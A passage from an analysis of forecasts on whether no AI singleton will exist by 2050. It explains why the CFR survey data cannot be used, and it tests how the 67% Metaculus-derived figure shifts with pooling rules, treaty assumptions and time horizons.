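The CFR survey is the biggest loss, because it has the most respondents and they are a different group from the people on Metaculus. CFR also asked respondents to rate their confidence on a five-point scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident", but these ratings can't be used to convert a slider position into a probability. The shares of respondents on each side don't help either, because they are consistent with a very wide range of average probabilities.

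That leaves one usable figure, from one community, Metaculus, so there is nothing to pool. The 67% is 100% minus that community's forecast, and calling it the combined view of experts would be misleading.

We can still check how much the answer changes under different choices. Each figure below shows the effect of changing only one choice, unless otherwise noted.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest Metaculus forecast, no singleton in 2050 | 67% |
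| Use the forecast from early 2025 | 50% |
| Average the two ends of the early-2025 range | 54.5% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds at those two ends | 57% |
| Also require that no binding treaty limits AI | 38–58% |
| Drop the assumption that transformative AI arrives | 72% |
| Ask about the end of 2035 | 85% |
| Pool with the 64% market, which implies 36% | 52% |
| Pool with that market and 25% from the Longterm Wiki | 43% |
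| Extremize with an exponent of 1.5 | 49–74% |

The row on treaties needs the most guesswork, starting with the earlier guess of a 13–20% chance of an effective treaty by 2035. The low end lowers the 67% to 58%. If the yearly chance implied by the high end held until 2050, the chance of a treaty by then would be 43%, which would lower the 67% to 38%. These figures assume that a treaty is equally likely whether or not a singleton would otherwise form, that no treaty collapses, and that the 33% for a singleton doesn't already include worlds run by a strong treaty.

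The figure that doesn't assume transformative AI arrives uses Anna's 80% chance that it does and her 90% chance that the world is multipolar if it doesn't. The 2035 figure spreads the 33% chance of a singleton evenly over the years, which probably puts too much of it before 2035 if transformative AI arrives late.

The choice of pooling rule matters much less than the choice of which forecasts to include. For 67% and 36%, the average and the geometric mean of the odds both give 52%. Adding the Longterm Wiki's 25% makes them 43% and 42%. The median of the three is noticeably lower, at 36%, because it is simply the middle forecast. By contrast, adding the 36% and 25% forecasts to the 67% lowers the average by 24 points.

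Anyone who quotes the 67% should therefore add that it comes from one site, is conditional on transformative AI arriving, and counts a world under a binding AI treaty as multipolar unless the treaty amounts to a singleton. They should also report the spread of forecasts. In early 2025, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for "no singleton" ranged from about 26% to 83%.
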